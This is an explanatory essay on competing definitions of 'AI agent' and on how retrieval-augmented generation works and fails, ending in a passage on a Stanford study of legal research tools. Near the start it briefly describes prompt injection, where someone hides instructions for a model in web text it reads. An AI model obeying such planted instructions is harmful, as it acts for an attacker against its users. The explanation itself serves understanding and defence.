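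According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, four British regulators, including the ICO, said in a joint paper in March 2026 that the critical feature of an agent is a cycle of planning and acting that completes a task in several steps. They concluded that retrieving information doesn't by itself make a system an agent. By this definition, a program that looks up one document and answers would not be an agent, but the research tool might be, because it plans each search based on earlier results.

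The main argument for requiring an agent to do more than search is that changes to the outside world create most of the practical and legal problems. A user can discard a poor report more easily than reverse a payment to the wrong person. This is a good reason to be more lenient with systems that only search, but a weaker reason to deny that they are agents, because searching can have effects too. A query may reveal a patient's illness to an outside company, and people may act on a misleading report. Tools that read web pages are also exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in the text it reads.

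### Who chooses the steps

Suppose a program collects a manager's new emails every morning, has a language model summarise them, and sends the manager the summary. Anthropic would call this a workflow, and OpenAI would not call it an agent, because a programmer fixed the steps. Many people outside those companies would probably call it an agent, since it does a useful job every day without help.

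The line is less clear when the programmer fixes some steps and leaves others to the model. In what Anthropic calls routing, for example, a model sorts incoming messages into refund requests, technical problems and general questions, and each kind goes to a different program. The model chooses what happens next, but only from options the programmer has set. Anthropic classes this as a workflow rather than an agent. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide an application's "control flow", meaning the order in which its parts run. The sorting program seems to be an agent under that definition.

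Anthropic also calls it a workflow when a central model divides a task into parts it chooses, sends them to other models and combines the results. Choosing the parts is a large decision that nobody has written in advance, but the system is presumably still a workflow because the program always goes through the same three stages.

This distinction matters for testing because an engineer can try every route through the email sorter but can't list all the routes a coding agent might take. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined jobs because they are more predictable, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. It also says that a single request to a model with some retrieved documents is enough for many applications.

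### One agent or several

The OECD and the EDPS reserve "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents. The AEPD also applies the term to a single agent, and the ICO defines it by the connection between a model and its tools. Anthropic counts some workflows that contain no agent as "agentic systems". So "agentic" is a narrower term than "agent" in the OECD's usage and a broader one in Anthropic's. A headline saying that a bank has adopted "agentic AI" could refer to several programs running together unsupervised for days or to a fixed procedure for summarising emails.

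Inria (2026) states that agentic AI has no broadly accepted legal or technical definition. It nevertheless uses the stricter sense of the term, listing coordination among several agents as one of the key characteristics of agentic AI.

The number of agents is a poor guide to what a system can do. The insurer Allianz uses seven specialised agents to process claims for spoiled food, according to Digital Watch. That is a narrower job than many single coding agents do. Splitting work among agents is an engineering decision. OpenAI advises developers to get as much as they can from one agent first, and to split the work if the instructions become too complicated or the model keeps choosing the wrong tool.

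The OECD's description of agentic AI combines multiple agents, long running times, unpredictable surroundings and little supervision, although these properties can occur separately. For example, one agent can work alone for days, and three agents can translate a sentence in seconds. If the concern is lack of supervision, asking about it directly would be clearer.

### Six systems under five definitions

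Six systems illustrate these disagreements. The first two are a thermostat with a fixed rule and a chatbot without tools or memory. The next two are the email summariser and the research tool described above. The fifth is a coding agent that edits and tests a program, chooses its own steps and keeps notes between sessions. The sixth is a team of such agents that divide a large project among themselves and work on it for days with little supervision. One definition in the table, from Brinnae Bent of Duke University, requires an agent to have a lasting effect on its environment, plan over several steps, and keep an up-to-date record of the situation (*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, 2025).

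| System | European Commission: "AI agent" | Anthropic: "agent" | OpenAI: "agent" | Bent: "agent" | OECD: "agentic AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, because it isn't AI | No | No | No | No |
| Plain chatbot | Unclear: is a reply an action? | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed email summariser | Probably | No, a workflow | No | No | No |
| Research tool that only searches | Yes | Yes | Unclear: it takes no outside action | Probably not | No |
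| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only one agent |
| Team of coding agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers are judgment calls. The thermostat senses and acts, as the Commission's description requires. But it applies a rule its designer supplied and doesn't infer anything, so it probably isn't an AI system in the first place.

The first four definitions classify the coding agent and the team the same way and differ mainly on the summariser and the research tool. Depending on the definition, a firm with one of each system could truthfully report in a survey that it uses two, three or four AI agents.

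Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, ran a survey that defined AI agents as autonomous software that operates with little or no direct human intervention. It received more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries. PPC Land reports that about half of the respondents used agents at work or planned to, while 38% had no plans to use them. The tools they most often named for agent work included ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which people can use either as agents or for ordinary questions and suggestions, so it's hard to know what each respondent counted as using an agent. The result is good evidence of interest in agents, but it combines current users with people who only plan to start.

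### A proposal to redefine "agent"

Bent argues that this looseness now causes harm. She opens with two papers on "agents" from the same AI conference. One describes a hierarchy of language models that makes medical decisions, and the other describes programs trained to play hide-and-seek and find treasure. A test that suits one system may reveal little about the other, so researchers who report results for "agents" may be measuring different abilities. Bent also worries that policymakers will copy definitions that researchers have already abandoned.

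Her proposal has two parts. The first is a minimum standard with three requirements:

1. The system's actions change its environment in a meaningful, lasting and measurable way.
2. It pursues goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapts those goals to circumstances.
3. It keeps an updated record of the state of its environment, which influences its decisions and persists between interactions.

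The second part grades any system that meets this standard on five dimensions: how it interacts with its environment, how complex its goals are, how consistently it operates over time, how well it learns, and how autonomous it is. Each dimension has three levels, called threshold, intermediate and advanced. Bent places an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner at the threshold level for interaction and goals. The vacuum reaches the intermediate level for consistency, because it stores maps and cleaning history, and for autonomy, because it returns to its charger without help. An assistant that manages someone's calendar and travel is intermediate on everything except learning, where it is at the threshold level.

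The grades are more useful than a bare label. Someone who reads that an assistant is fairly autonomous but learns little knows better what to expect from it than someone who reads only that it is an agent. The five dimensions apply to robots and game-playing programs as well as language models.

The minimum standard is less convincing. Words such as "meaningful" leave room for the same arguments that the standard should settle. Bent accepts that language models with tools are an edge case whose status depends on the details, but people argue about these products most. The third requirement could also exclude obvious agents. If the gardening club's agent kept a full record during each job but started afresh the next time, its record wouldn't persist between interactions, even though it had booked the room and invited everyone.

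Bent doesn't apply the standard consistently either. She rules out older expert systems, which answer questions from a fixed set of rules, partly because they can't learn. But learning is one of the five graded dimensions, not one of the three requirements. She treats the vacuum cleaner in her example as an agent even though it can't improve through experience.

Bent acknowledges that the field has no robust measurements for her five dimensions, so two assessors could give the same product different grades. She also considers the objection that a stricter definition might exclude promising research. The computer scientist Andrew Ng takes a more inclusive view, pointing to a grey zone between prompting a model once and running a system that plans and uses tools over many steps. Bent replies that her dimensions keep most of that flexibility. She doesn't propose to enforce the standard and hopes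 that researchers will use it because it helps them.

### Scales of autonomy

Other researchers also prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree rather than yes or no. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents with an "agentic profile" that combines autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect the world), goal complexity, and generality across kinds of task. The ICO mentions the same four measures and adds how far a system can achieve a goal without being told how.

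Simpler scales rank systems in a single order. The CIANum has five levels, from programs that follow fixed rules to systems that finish a task without a human taking part in any intermediate decision. The British regulators' five levels are tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. An assistant plans a few steps but leaves the user to carry them out, while an operator does a limited job from start to finish once someone authorises it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, places a system at the first agentic level when a model's output can direct what the program does next, and at the top level when the system can coordinate several agents.

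These scales don't all measure the same thing, so which of two systems counts as more autonomous can depend on the scale. The email summariser has high-action autonomy on the OECD's levels because it sends its message every morning without anyone's approval. But it doesn't reach even the first agentic level on Hugging Face's scale, because the model inside it has no influence over the steps. A coding agent that must ask before every edit is the reverse case, since the model chooses all the steps but a person has to approve each change.

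Assessments of which levels current products have reached also go out of date quickly. In March 2026 the British regulators considered their top two levels largely theoretical. In August Darous described the CIANum's highest level as still in the future for systems built on language models. Yet a coding agent in Claude Code's Auto mode can already finish some tasks without asking its user to approve anything, which seems to meet the CIANum's description of that level for those tasks.

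Even with a scale, yes-or-no decisions are still necessary. If a law requires companies to keep records of what their agents do, each company needs to know whether its product is covered. But a scale lets lawmakers set different cutoffs for different duties. For example, they could require disclosure from any system that writes to customers, and detailed records only from those that act without approval.

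A system's official level of autonomy may also differ from its autonomy in practice. A system that needs approval for every payment officially has low action autonomy. But if it sends a clerk 400 requests a day and the clerk approves them all without reading them, there is almost no human check. Digital Watch reports the British regulators' view that the mere presence of a person with no real ability to intervene does not satisfy UK data protection law when an automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

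### Agent washing

Sellers benefit from some of the confusion about agents. "Agent washing", by analogy with "greenwashing", is the practice of marketing an ordinary chatbot or piece of automation as an AI agent. The ICO has seen companies call chatbots agents when they have no connection to outside tools. Don Schuerman, chief technology officer of the software company Pegasystems, said in Tech Brew's *What is an AI agent?* that people were "sticking the agent name" on anything that does something with a language model. A speaker at an IT Revolution event described most so-called agents as old workflow software with a new label, and said marketers had called the same products copilots a year earlier and chatbots the year before that.

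Companies have a commercial incentive to call their products "agents". Searches for "AI agent" and "agentic AI" rose sharply from November 2024, as Darous notes, and Google Cloud has projected that the market could reach $1 trillion between 2035 and 2040. The ICO reports that some people see agentic AI as the possible payoff for years of investment in generative AI. A firm that sells "automation" may look old-fashioned beside a competitor that sells "agents", even if the two products do the same thing. Many of the best-known definitions also come from companies that sell products for building agents. Google Cloud's explanation of the term, for instance, includes reasons to run agents on its own Cloud Run service.

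Calling a chatbot an "agent" isn't always dishonest, because the salesperson may be following an older use of the word. Pegasystems used it for at least two decades, usually for background programs, starting long before current language models existed. "Conversational agent" is also an established term for a program that talks with people, whether or not it can do anything else. The label is misleading when the buyer reasonably expects the product to complete tasks but it only answers questions.

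A product isn't worse because it isn't an agent. A company that needs the same five-step check on every invoice may be better off with a fixed workflow, which will usually be cheaper and easier to test. Buyers can learn more by asking what the product can change, who chooses its steps, and which actions need approval than by asking whether it is an agent.

Karen Panetta, an engineering professor at Tufts University, is concerned about unlabelled agents. She told Tech Brew that agents would increasingly be embedded in other technology, and that the public wouldn't know when one was making a decision for them. For example, a bank might use the word "agent" for a chatbot that can only give opening hours, but not tell customers that an agent decides whether to block their cards.

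## How retrieval-augmented generation works

Some definitions of "agent" include systems that only look up information, and others don't. Retrieval-augmented generation is one way to look up information, and it is easier to describe exactly than an agent because it is a procedure.

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that answers questions about its 900-page staff handbook. The handbook wasn't in the language model's training data. All 900 pages might not fit in the context window, and including them with every question would be slow and expensive. With RAG, the software finds a few paragraphs that look relevant and gives the model only those.

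Guidance from Germany's data protection authorities, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Datenschutzrechtliche Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), describes the usual procedure:

1. The software splits the documents into short passages, which engineers call chunks.
2. A program called an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A database stores the vectors with the passages.
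3. When a user asks a question, the same embedding model converts the question into a vector.
4. A search program, the retriever, finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector.
5. The software puts these passages into the context window along with the question.
6. The language model generates an answer.

Retrieval does not change the language model, so if the hospital changes a rule, it only has to replace the old passages in the database. But the model keeps what it learned in training, and the German authorities warn that this knowledge can end up in an answer even when the operator wants only facts from the documents.

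### Splitting the documents

A passage should be short enough to cover one subject and long enough to make sense by itself. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*, suggest about 128 tokens (words or parts of words) for answering questions and 512 for summarising long documents, but add that there is "no golden rule". The simplest method cuts the text after a fixed number of tokens, even mid-sentence. Other methods cut at the ends of sentences, at section headings, or where the topic changes.

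Splitting a document in the wrong place can separate a rule from its exception. Suppose the handbook states: "Staff may carry over five days of annual leave. Those returning from parental leave may carry over all of it." If the software splits the text between these sentences, the second passage no longer shows that "it" means annual leave, and the retriever may miss that passage. A nurse who has just returned from parental leave would then read that she can carry over five days, and because the answer correctly references the handbook, she would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

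Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system similar to those companies use and studied its mistakes in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. When asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the system gave a vague answer about location, climate and terrain. The source document had a better explanation: the country faces the ocean where 60% of the world's typhoons form. But the retriever ranked that passage too low because it called the Philippines only "the country".

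Many systems let neighbouring passages overlap, so the text around a cut appears in both. Leung and colleagues recommend small overlaps, while one of OpenAI's file-search tools defaults to an overlap of 400 tokens in passages of 800, according to its documentation. But *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found that overlap brought no measurable benefit and made the database more expensive to build. The experiment used factual questions about Wikipedia articles, so overlap might still help with a handbook full of exceptions.

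### Turning text into numbers

Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the passage about annual leave has the vector (0.9, 0.1), a passage about parking has (0.1, 0.9), and the question "Can I roll over my holiday?" has (0.8, 0.2). A common way to compare two vectors is to multiply the matching numbers and add the results. The leave passage scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the parking passage scores 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The retriever would select the leave passage, even though the nurse wrote "holiday" where the handbook has "annual leave".

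OpenAI gives a similar example with the question "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" scores 0% for words shared with the question but 65% for similarity of meaning. "When I ate the moon cake, it was delicious" scores 40% for shared words and 28% for meaning.

A retrieved passage can be related to a question without answering it. Leung and colleagues' system was asked which year a company's corporate governance report was for. The correct answer was 2018. The retriever found many passages from the right report, but none gave its year. The model responded that the report didn't specify a year but seemed to cover events from 2018 and 2021.

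There is also a mathematical limit on what a retriever can do with one vector per passage. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a retriever that must be able to return any set of *k* passages out of *n*, depending on the question. Scores run from −1 to 1, and each passage in the set must beat every passage outside it by at least 2γ. They prove that each vector then needs at least this many numbers:

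log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different sets of *k* passages. For a million passages, sets of 100 and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 425 numbers per vector. With shorter vectors, some sets can't be retrieved by that margin with any question. The true requirement is probably much higher. For 100 passages and sets of two, the formula gives a minimum of 4, but the researchers needed more than 18 numbers even when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test.

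The researchers also wrote 50,000 short descriptions of invented people's likes and asked questions such as "Who likes apples?", each of which matched two descriptions. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the matching descriptions in their top 100 results. BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question, was almost perfect. But in a smaller version of the test with synonyms in the descriptions, BM25's score fell by almost 90%. The researchers designed the test to be difficult for embedding models, and most handbooks would be easier. With this kind of failure, someone who asks which wards accept student volunteers might see only three of the five, with no sign that any are missing.

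### Fetching the passages

Comparing a question with every vector in a large database is slow, so most databases use an approximate search, which is much faster but occasionally misses a close match. Many systems also combine vector search with keyword search, then use a second model, called a reranker, to compare the question with each candidate passage more carefully. OpenAI's file-search tool does all of this, and also rewrites the user's question and splits complicated questions into several searches.

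A useful passage can still fall just below the cutoff. One of Leung and colleagues' questions was which of two defendants had received the longer prison term. The retriever found both terms, but the reranker dropped the passage containing the eight-year term. The model then named the defendant who had received four years, and the user's only clue that this was wrong was an added remark that the context did not include the other defendant's term.

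The Datenschutzkonferenz notes that passages can be logically connected without being similar in meaning. For example, a nurse's leave might depend on her pay grade, which the handbook defines in another chapter. A question about leave may not lead the retriever to that chapter. An AI agent may find it, because it can read the passage on leave and then search for "pay grade".

Old documents cause another problem. If last year's handbook is still in the database, the retriever may return it because its wording is almost identical to this year's. The user would then see an outdated answer that cites a real document. Deleting the old handbook may not help immediately, since OpenAI warns that search results can include text from a file for a short time after it is removed.

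### Generating the answer

The language model now has the question and the passages, often with an instruction to use only those passages. Retrieving more passages is more likely to include the right one, but it also adds irrelevant text. Bennani found that answers from Mistral-8B, a fairly small model, got worse once the passages exceeded about 2,500 tokens. OpenAI's default settings allow up to 20 passages of 800 tokens, or 16,000 tokens in total. Larger models may handle long contexts better.

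Even with the right passages, the model can misread them or add something. When Leung and colleagues' system summarised a patient's medical history, it described a history of Parkinson's disease, although the patient had been generally healthy before his symptoms began. The model can also treat missing information as evidence that something didn't happen. In another example, the model was asked how much money a company had raised in December 2018. The passages covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing.

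If the retrieved documents don't contain the answer, it is better for the model to say so. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied when models do this. It calls the context "sufficient" if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

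The best models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well with sufficient context. Without it, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. But leading models were still right 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient, partly because they could fill gaps from their training. A system that always declined in such cases would therefore withhold many correct answers. These models are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current ones perform.

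A passage can also contain a false answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context (2026)*, researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and told small models to decline when the evidence was misleading. This didn't reliably work. A model can't detect a believable error in a single passage unless it has other information to compare it with.

### Which step fails most

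Leung and colleagues tested their system on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, and counted 832 wrong answers. Their automatic classifier attributed about 29% of these to splitting, 31% to retrieval, 7% to reranking and 33% to generation. Pure fabrication was the main problem in only 34 answers. The classifier's figures are rough, because it agreed with human reviewers about the responsible step only 58% of the time, and the reviewers blamed retrieval more often.

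The researchers then changed the system to cut between sentences and to fetch more passages. Wrong answers fell to 534, which raised the share of correct answers from 73% to 83%. Generation now accounted for 54% of errors, mostly because there were fewer errors of other kinds. In *TaSR-RAG* (2026), which describes a system for questions that need several steps of reasoning, 64.5% of failures occurred after retrieval and reranking. The weakest step in RAG therefore depends on the documents, the questions and what the developers have already fixed.

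### The paper that introduced the term

The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), a paper mainly by researchers at Facebook. "NLP" stands for natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The system in the paper had three parts:

- **The index** contained Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words.
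- **The retriever** was Dense Passage Retriever (DPR). It used two copies of a Google language model called BERT, one to turn passages into vectors and one to turn questions into vectors. It scored each passage by multiplying and adding, as in the hospital example, and converted the scores into weights.
- **The generator** was BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

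Lewis and colleagues trained the retriever and generator together on pairs of questions and answers, without specifying which passages to fetch. When a passage made the correct answer more probable, training adjusted the question's vector to favour that passage. The passage vectors stayed fixed, because recalculating all 21 million during training would have taken a lot of computation. The six-step procedure described earlier doesn't need this joint training.

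Training the retriever and BART together didn't always work. In early experiments with tasks such as writing stories, the retriever sometimes learned to fetch the same passages for every input, and BART learned to ignore them.

### Two ways to combine passages

The retriever usually finds several passages, and each may support a different answer. Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. In the formulas below, *x* is the question, *z* is a passage, *y* is a possible answer, and *y*ᵢ is its *i*th token. Σ is a sum over the retrieved passages, and Π is a product over the answer's tokens.

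RAG-Sequence calculates the probability of the whole answer under each passage, then takes a weighted average:

P(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ [ P(*z* | *x*) × Π P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *z*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁) ]

RAG-Token takes a weighted average for each token, then multiplies the averages:

P(*y* | *x*) ≈ Π [ Σ P(*z* | *x*) × P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *z*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁) ]

P(*z* | *x*) is the weight the retriever gives to a passage. The last term in each formula is the probability BART gives to the next token, given the question, the passage and the answer so far.

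Suppose the retriever finds two passages with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a possible answer has two words, each a single token. The words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 given the first passage, and 0.2 and 0.5 given the second.

- **RAG-Sequence:** 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.8) + 0.3 × (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.504 + 0.030 = 0.534
- **RAG-Token:** (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) × (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.69 × 0.71 ≈ 0.490

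The results differ because RAG-Sequence treats the whole answer as coming from one passage. The first word is much more probable under the first passage, so it is evidence for that passage and raises its effective weight for the second word from 0.7 to 0.63/0.69, or about 0.91. RAG-Token uses the original weights of 0.7 and 0.3 again for the second word, so the passage that fits the answer badly has more influence than it does in RAG-Sequence.

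RAG-Token does better when an answer needs facts from different passages. Suppose two passages have equal weight in producing a two-word answer. With the first passage, the words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and with the second, 0.1 and 0.9. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.09, while RAG-Token gives it 0.25.

In an example from the paper, the system had to write a clue for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* whose answer was "Hemingway". One passage mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*. RAG-Token wrote a clue with both titles, and each passage had the most influence at the start of the title it contained. After that, neither passage dominated, apparently because BART had learned the titles in training and could finish them without the passages.

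### Results in 2020

Lewis and colleagues compared their system with three others. T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, answered from its training alone. REALM, also from Google, and an earlier system that used DPR searched documents and copied answers from them. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted answer. TriviaQA has two columns because researchers used two sets of test questions.

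| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA, standard test | TriviaQA, Wikipedia test | WebQuestions | CuratedTrec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B with extra training | 36.6 | – | 60.5 | 44.7 | – |
| REALM | 40.4 | – | – | 40.7 | 46.8 |
| DPR system | 41.5 | 57.9 | – | 41.1 | 50.6 |
| RAG-Token | 44.1 | 55.2 | 66.1 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
| RAG-Sequence | 44.5 | 56.8 | 68.0 | 45.2 | 52.2 |

The best score on every test came from one of the two RAG versions, except on the standard TriviaQA test, where the DPR system did slightly better. RAG had about 626 million parameters, far fewer than T5-11B. But it failed to match an accepted answer on more than half of the Natural Questions test, which uses questions people typed into Google.

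On that test, RAG was right 11.8% of the time when none of the fetched passages contained the answer. A system that copies its answers from the passages would have scored zero on those questions. A correct answer from a RAG system therefore may not have come from its documents.

The researchers also tested whether they could update the system by replacing its index. They listed 82 political offices, such as president of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. Without retraining the model, they asked it who held each office, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date as the index.

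| Wikipedia index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Changing the index changed the answers, which was strong evidence that a developer could update a RAG system's facts without retraining its model, at least for simple questions. But about 30% of the answers were wrong even with the right index.

Patrick Lewis, the paper's lead author, apologised for the acronym "RAG" in an interview with Merritt (2023) for the NVIDIA article *What Is Retrieval-Augmented Generation, aka RAG?*. He said the team had always planned to find a nicer-sounding name, but when they had to write the paper, "no one had a better idea". They "would have put more thought into the name" had they known how widely their work would spread.

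## How the meaning of retrieval-augmented generation widened

In 2020, "RAG" meant one kind of model, with a retriever and a generator that Lewis and colleagues had trained together. People have since dropped the original conditions one at a time, and now use the term for almost any system that looks something up before it answers.

Writers first dropped the requirement that the parts be trained together. Wu and colleagues define RAG as augmenting a language model with an external knowledge base, regardless of how the parts were trained. Their survey includes methods that never put a passage into the context window, such as turning documents into small sets of extra parameters and merging the most relevant sets into the model when a question arrives. Retrieval doesn't have to use vectors either. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025)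 accept a simple keyword search as the retrieval step.

Most recently, the term has widened to include systems in which the language model controls the search. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, distinguishes two meanings. In RAG "in the narrow sense", the software uses the user's question to search a prepared collection, and the language model is not involved until the passages have been retrieved. In "agentic RAG", the model decides what to retrieve and requests it with tool calls.

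Some writers now attribute the newer meaning to the 2020 paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Lewis and colleagues for a method that lets the model "place a call to external data". But in the 2020 system, the retriever ran on every question, and the generator did not call it. The broadest definition is in hamel.dev's *Q: Is RAG dead?* (2025), an answer to developers' questions, which defines RAG as using retrieval to give a model relevant context.

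### Web search, pasted files, agents and memory

Suppose the nurse from the hospital example asks about parental leave again, this time with four different products.

The first is a chatbot that searches the web. Weber counts this as agentic RAG but not as RAG in the narrow sense, because the model writes the search request and nobody has prepared the web pages in a vector database. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also treats web search as retrieval augmentation. But if the chatbot answers from its training without searching, that answer is not retrieval-augmented, even if the product has RAG.

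The second product has a context window large enough for the whole handbook, so the nurse pastes it in. Nothing selects the relevant passages, so this isn't RAG even under hamel.dev's definition. *Derivation Prompting* (2026), which tried the method with Claude models, describes it as "avoiding the retrieval step". Other products split an uploaded file into passages and search those, which is RAG. The nurse might see the same upload button in both kinds of product, but only one that searches can fail to retrieve the sentence about parental leave.

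The third product is an agent that decides when to search the handbook. Weber calls this agentic RAG, and *RAVine* (2025) describes such "agentic search" as a more autonomous kind of RAG. A programmer's blog post, AkitaOnRails' *Is RAG Dead?* (2026), instead defines RAG as splitting documents, converting the pieces into vectors, and searching a vector database. An agent that searches a vector database this way fits that definition but not Weber's narrow sense of RAG, because the model controls the search. Weber's agentic RAG also includes an agent that searches ordinary files for exact words, even though it uses none of these techniques.

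The fourth product uses the fact that the nurse mentioned her pregnancy last month. If the software stores old conversations and fetches the relevant ones, it follows the usual RAG procedure, with the nurse's remarks in place of the handbook. If it instead adds the same short summary of her to every conversation, it retrieves nothing. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes RAG as one way to address the model's limited memory, but its examples are a corporate database and Wikipedia. Hamel.dev's definition would include stored conversations. Someone who thinks of RAG as consulting authoritative documents probably wouldn't count them, since the nurse may have been wrong about her entitlement when she first mentioned it.

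### The claim that RAG is dead

Programmers spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing about whether RAG is "dead". One argument is that context windows are now large enough to make it unnecessary. GPT-4 originally accepted 8,192 tokens, or roughly 12 pages according to *RAG is dead* (2025), so developers had to choose which fragments of a longer document to include. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) notes that Gemini 1.5 later accepted 2 million. At the same number of tokens per page, the hospital's 900-page handbook comes to about 614,000 tokens and would fit.

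The other argument is that agents search better. According to daily.dev's summary of *The RAG Obituary*, a developer of financial research tools prefers agents with simple tools such as grep, which finds exact text in files. These agents can read complete documents and follow cross-references, such as the one from leave to pay grades in the hospital's handbook.

Research results are more mixed. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 did better on several tests with entire documents than with retrieved passages, but had to process far more text. In another experiment, a model with a 4,000-token window and simple retrieval matched a 16,000-token version that received the full document. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues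 as finding that long context performs better when resources permit, while retrieval costs less. It also notes that recent studies reach contradictory conclusions. LightOn, which sells retrieval technology, estimates in *RAG is Dead, Long Live RAG* (2025) that retrieval is 8 to 82 times cheaper for typical workloads.

The better method also depends on the question. According to *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025), long context works better when the evidence is spread evenly across several documents, and RAG works better when only a few passages matter and the retriever finds them. Long context would suit "How does the handbook treat part-time staff differently?", while RAG would suit "How many days can I carry over?", which needs only one paragraph. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes systems that combine the methods by retrieving passages first and reading the full source only when the passages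 aren't enough.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "RAG" means. AkitaOnRails announces the end of the "mandatory vector DB". Hamel.dev had already objected in 2025 that a viral article on the death of RAG attacked only simple vector search for coding agents. Ben Clavié similarly argues in a talk, *I don't use RAG, I just retrieve documents*, that what has died is the idea of handling everything with a single vector. Pinecone (2025), which sells a vector database, says that RAG has "evolved" and counts agents' searches as part of it. A coding agent that uses grep can therefore be evidence of RAG's decline or of its success, depending on the definition, even though nobody disputes what the agent does.

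The narrower claim, that developers no longer need a vector database to let a model use a document, is largely right, and for a single handbook they may be better off without one. But a model may still need to look things up, because a context window of any size contains only what a person or program puts into it. A hospital group with millions of pages, or one that changed its leave policy this morning, still needs a way to find the right text.

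### Three promises in one advertisement

The best-known public claim about RAG is that it stops hallucination. Companies that sell legal research tools made this claim especially strongly, because lawyers had got into trouble for citing cases that ChatGPT invented. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said in 2023 that its product "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said in 2024 that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw tool. LexisNexis, its main competitor, advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations.

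Such claims combine three separate ones: that the answer cites a real source, that the source supports the answer, and that the source is true. Suppose the hospital's chatbot tells the nurse that she can carry over ten days of leave, and cites page 212 of the handbook. That page may not exist, it may give the limit as five days, or it may say ten days but come from last year's edition.

An answer is correct if its source is accurate and supports it. Citing a real source doesn't guarantee that the source is accurate or that it supports the answer. An answer can also be correct by chance while citing an irrelevant page.

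LexisNexis's claim covered only whether the source existed. Jeff Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told Legal Dive that "linked" meant a user could check the reference through a hyperlink. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

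Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested the companies' claims in spring 2024. They compared GPT-4, which had no access to outside documents, with three RAG products: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

The researchers tested the tools on 202 questions, which they had registered publicly beforehand so that they couldn't later pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general legal research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Seventy depended on a particular place or time, such as whether a court had overturned a case. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian could be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

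People with legal expertise graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that had no citations. A separate grader checked 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
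| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 17% |

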